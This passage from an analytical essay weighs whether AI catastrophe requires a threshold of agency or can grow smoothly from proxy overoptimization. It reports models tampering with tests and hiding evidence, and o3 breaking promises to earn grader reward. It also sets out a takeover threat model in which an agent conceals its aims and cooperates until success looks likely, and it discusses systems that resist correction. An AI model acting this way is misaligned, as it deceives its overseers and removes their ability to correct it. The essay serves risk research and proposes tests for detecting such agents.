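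*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that people are causing a mass extinction of other species without intending to. But the people clearing forests do have plans, and the extinctions are a side effect. The example shows that an agent can do enormous damage without aiming to, but not that something with no aims could do the same.

### The argument for a threshold

The opposing argument also has three premises:

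- The smooth curves come from systems too weak to plan around their proxy.
- True reward drops suddenly when a new strategy comes within reach.
- A catastrophe takes sustained planning in the world.

If all three are true, risk could stay low while systems improve, then jump when they can carry out long plans.

Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. This is less true of newer models. Some tamper with tests and hide the evidence, and o3 became more sensitive to its grader during training, though with no clear jump.

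Sudden drops have happened, but the clearest ones involved simple agents that learned one trick. They are evidence that a change of strategy can be abrupt, but not that it depends on any particular level of agency.

Soares relies on human evolution instead. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and this gave apes hunger and a liking for sex. When their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and instead invented condoms. Yet humans also used machines to overtake every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Soares argues that a system can learn the same lessons about how to think well from many different tasks, but nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its developers want.

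The rise of human power is only one case, and how sudden it looks depends on the time scale. Human flight appears almost as soon as humans do on a chart of the history of life, but on a chart of human history it comes after tens of thousands of years in which people with much the same brains couldn't fly. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, attributes most human power to knowledge that people share and accumulate. Without it, a Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. If Grace is right, a modest increase in one system's intelligence wouldn't by itself produce a jump in power. But AI systems can start with much of that accumulated knowledge, and Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so they might skip the long period of accumulation that humans needed.

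A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether accurate thinking and the determined pursuit of goals have to develop together. Mass and energy are equivalent, but people learned to release huge amounts of energy without gaining the ability to manufacture matter in bulk. Two abilities could likewise share a deep structure and still appear at very different times, so a system might do superhuman science well before it resisted being switched off.

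*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* takes a middle view. It divides the development of advanced AI into three phases with no sharp boundaries, but predicts that each will have dynamics that were absent before. If so, a trend from one phase could fail to hold in the next, even if there is no clear point where one ends and the other begins.

The claim about sustained planning is convincing for one kind of catastrophe, an AI takeover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects any plan to take control of humanity to be complex and to cover a long period. In early 2025, it judged that leading models could plan effectively over only fairly few steps. That limit has risen quickly, and even METR's lower estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was over 11 hours. But the estimate came mostly from software tasks in a test environment, so it doesn't show how close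 such a model is to carrying out a long plan against human opposition.

Other catastrophes may need less planning from the AI. Grace points out that a system without goals can do nearly the same thinking as an agent if a person decides what to ask it for. Suppose a power company generates 60,000 possible control settings for its grid, scores them with a flawed simulator and applies the highest-scoring one. The program only selects a setting, since the company provides the goal and the access to the grid. If that setting causes a long blackout, the harm will have happened without any AI system crossing a threshold of agency. To cover this case, the threshold would have to apply to people and their tools together, and people could already plan without these tools.

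### When harm has its own threshold

Even if a cause grows smoothly, its effects may not. Suppose AI-run services produce serious faults, and engineers can fix 100 a day. The engineers can keep up with 90 new faults a day, but at 101 a day they have 365 unfixed faults after a year, and at 150 they have 18,250. This threshold comes from the engineers' limited capacity to fix faults, and it exists even if the services have no goals.

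Christiano describes a more dangerous version, in which a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions they weren't trained for. Their failures then push other systems into unfamiliar conditions. Past some level of dependence on automation, people can't recover from such a cascade.

An agent can create a threshold by waiting until a takeover is likely enough to succeed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system that wanted to seize control of its own reward would hide this until it had a workable plan. Suppose it values continued cooperation at 1 point, a successful takeover at 2 and a failed one at 0. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected value than cooperating only if the chance of success is above 50%. As systems improve, that chance could rise smoothly from 1% to 99%, but the system's behaviour would change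 abruptly at 50%. Researchers who measured the curve only below that point would see a cooperative system, however much data they collected.

Christiano makes a similar argument about AI systems that seek influence. At first, these systems can best gain influence by being useful. Once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure, that incentive disappears, and the result can be a "rapid phase transition" to a world where humans lose control. This is a better argument for a threshold tied to agency than the traffic simulation, because it explains why earlier good behaviour wouldn't be reassuring. It still depends on training producing systems with such aims, which Christiano finds very plausible, though he doesn't claim to know how often it would happen.

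Failed attempts might also give some warning. Suppose systems' break-even points are spread evenly between a 20% and an 80% chance of success. When the actual chance is 30%, a sixth of the systems would try, and 70% of those attempts would fail. But if most deployed systems were copies of one model, they might all have the same break-even point. Christiano adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

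### Does optimization turn small errors into large ones?

Some philosophers doubt that bad proxies lead to catastrophe, with or without a threshold of agency. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The argument's premises are that people will be able to build powerful agentic AI, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that misaligned versions will be much easier to build than aligned ones. According to the argument, some of the misaligned systems will then seek power over humans, on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity.

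Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it threatens nobody. An agent can also find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because other things matter too. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that care so little about disempowering humanity, or so much about something else, that they would accept humanity's disempowerment. Thorstad thinks the known examples fall far short of this, including one in which an agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head.

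Grace likewise asks how close to human values is close enough. AI systems that learn from photographs draw convincing faces and very rarely leave out the nose. Grace suggests that if they learned values as well as they learn faces, their errors might be no larger than the differences between different people's values.

The overoptimization curves are useful evidence that a small average error doesn't guarantee a small loss when a system searches hard. Grace's comparison is about typical outputs, but strong optimization selects extreme ones. A program can draw realistic faces nearly every time, while the image that a face detector scores highest looks nothing like a person. The reward model in the Reddit project was accurate on ordinary summaries, but summaries heavily optimized against it were poor.

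Grace answers that useful systems may not search that hard. A house-tidying robot could run on a huge number of "if X, then do Y" rules. It would tidy the house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to pursue tidiness harder. Customers may even prefer such systems, since a relentless optimizer with slightly wrong goals causes trouble for its owner too. How much error people can tolerate thus depends partly on how much searching the system does, and Grace treats that as an open empirical question.

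Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but a single answer in a chat involves no optimization pressure. Late in its training, o3 either mostly kept its promises or mostly broke them, depending on what it had learned about its grader. A model that knows what people want may still not do it when something else earns more reward.

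Even so, the curves don't fill the gap that Thorstad identifies. They show that optimization can magnify an error in a proxy. None of the policies in the 2022 experiments sought power over anyone, so those curves can't show how much power a misaligned system would seek.

### Selection on a system and agency in it

A third position is that the curves measure selection applied to a system and give little evidence about any goals the system has. This position draws on the forum post *Selection vs Control*, which distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each one and keep the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, acts in the world and gets only one path through it, so it can't try every route and then choose the best.

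The horizontal axis of a best-of-n curve shows how much selection was applied, which doesn't determine how agentic the result is. If engineers test 60,000 designs for a bottle cap and keep the best, then do the same with 60,000 guidance programs for a missile, both searches apply about 10 nats of selection, but only the second produces a device that pursues a moving target.

*Selection vs Control* arranges such objects by how agent-like they are, from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, which search through moves before choosing one. It suggests that things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program. A system without internal search might still pursue the wrong outcome powerfully, although it wouldn't carry out a planned betrayal.

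On this view, overoptimization curves are good evidence about harm without agency, but researchers need other evidence to judge whether catastrophe requires agency. This view fits the experiments better than either of the other two arguments. Gao and colleagues said their curves could not capture deliberate manipulation, and the o3 experiments needed a different method.

Selection and agency aren't completely separate, because selection can produce agents. If developers reward success on long tasks, training will tend to favour systems that plan. An agent can also contain a selection process, as the chess program does. A stock-trading agent that drafts 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted profit is running best-of-1,000 on its own plans. The overoptimization curve could describe how the quality of the chosen plan changes as the agent considers more of them. But researchers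 would have to measure that quality by the plan's consequences in the world, where carrying out one plan can change which options are available next.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* combines selection and agency in one argument. It argues that strong optimization eventually breaks the link between proxy and goal, and that an agentic system also learns to resist correction. The danger could therefore begin at two points, one where the proxy stops tracking the goal and another where the system becomes too capable for people to contain. The paper argues that nobody can locate either point in advance and recommends limiting optimization, either by stopping early with a margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

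The claim about the proxy is too strong for narrow tasks, where researchers with a trustworthy gold measure have predicted parts of the curve and the onset of known exploits. The claim is more plausible for a general-purpose system, because no gold measure covers everything people want. Limiting selection pressure is also a crude way to limit agency, as the bottle cap and missile examples show. Restricting tools, planning and access to the world would address agency more directly.

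### What new data could show

The two arguments lead to different expectations, and researchers could test some of them.

| Evidence | If risk grows smoothly without agency | If risk needs a threshold of agency |
|---|---|---|
| More capable policies trained on the same proxy | Losses grow steadily | Losses stay small until policies can plan around the proxy |
| The same selection pressure, but longer plans and more tools | Harm depends mostly on the pressure | Harm stays low until plans reach a certain length |
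| Systems without goals running critical services | Accidents grow with deployment and can become catastrophic | Accidents happen but stay containable |
| Incidents before a catastrophe | Many of intermediate size | Few of intermediate size |

Someone who holds the third position would expect selection pressure to predict harm poorly unless researchers also know what the system can do and what it aims at. The most useful experiment would vary selection pressure independently of agency. Researchers could apply best-of-n with several values of n to agents with the same proxy, allowing some agents one step and others a hundred, in a simulated company where the harm from every action is known. If harm rose with n even for the one-step agents, and extra steps added little, agency would look less important. If harm barely rose with n until the agents had many steps, a threshold would look more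 likely, at least for the harms in that simulation.

Soares expects systems to do better on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, so good scores on those tests don't count against that view. Soares acknowledges that this is inconvenient and says the prediction could change with a technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn. The second condition is vague because Soares doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them.

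According to Grace, if the forces towards agency were weak, companies would have no trouble building systems without goals, training would never produce an agent by accident, and incoherent systems would not make themselves more coherent. These conditions are easier to check, but even if they held up to some level of capability, they might not hold beyond it.

An agent that was waiting for a workable plan would pass ordinary tests until it had one. To detect it earlier, researchers would have to give it a test that it mistook for a real opportunity to succeed.
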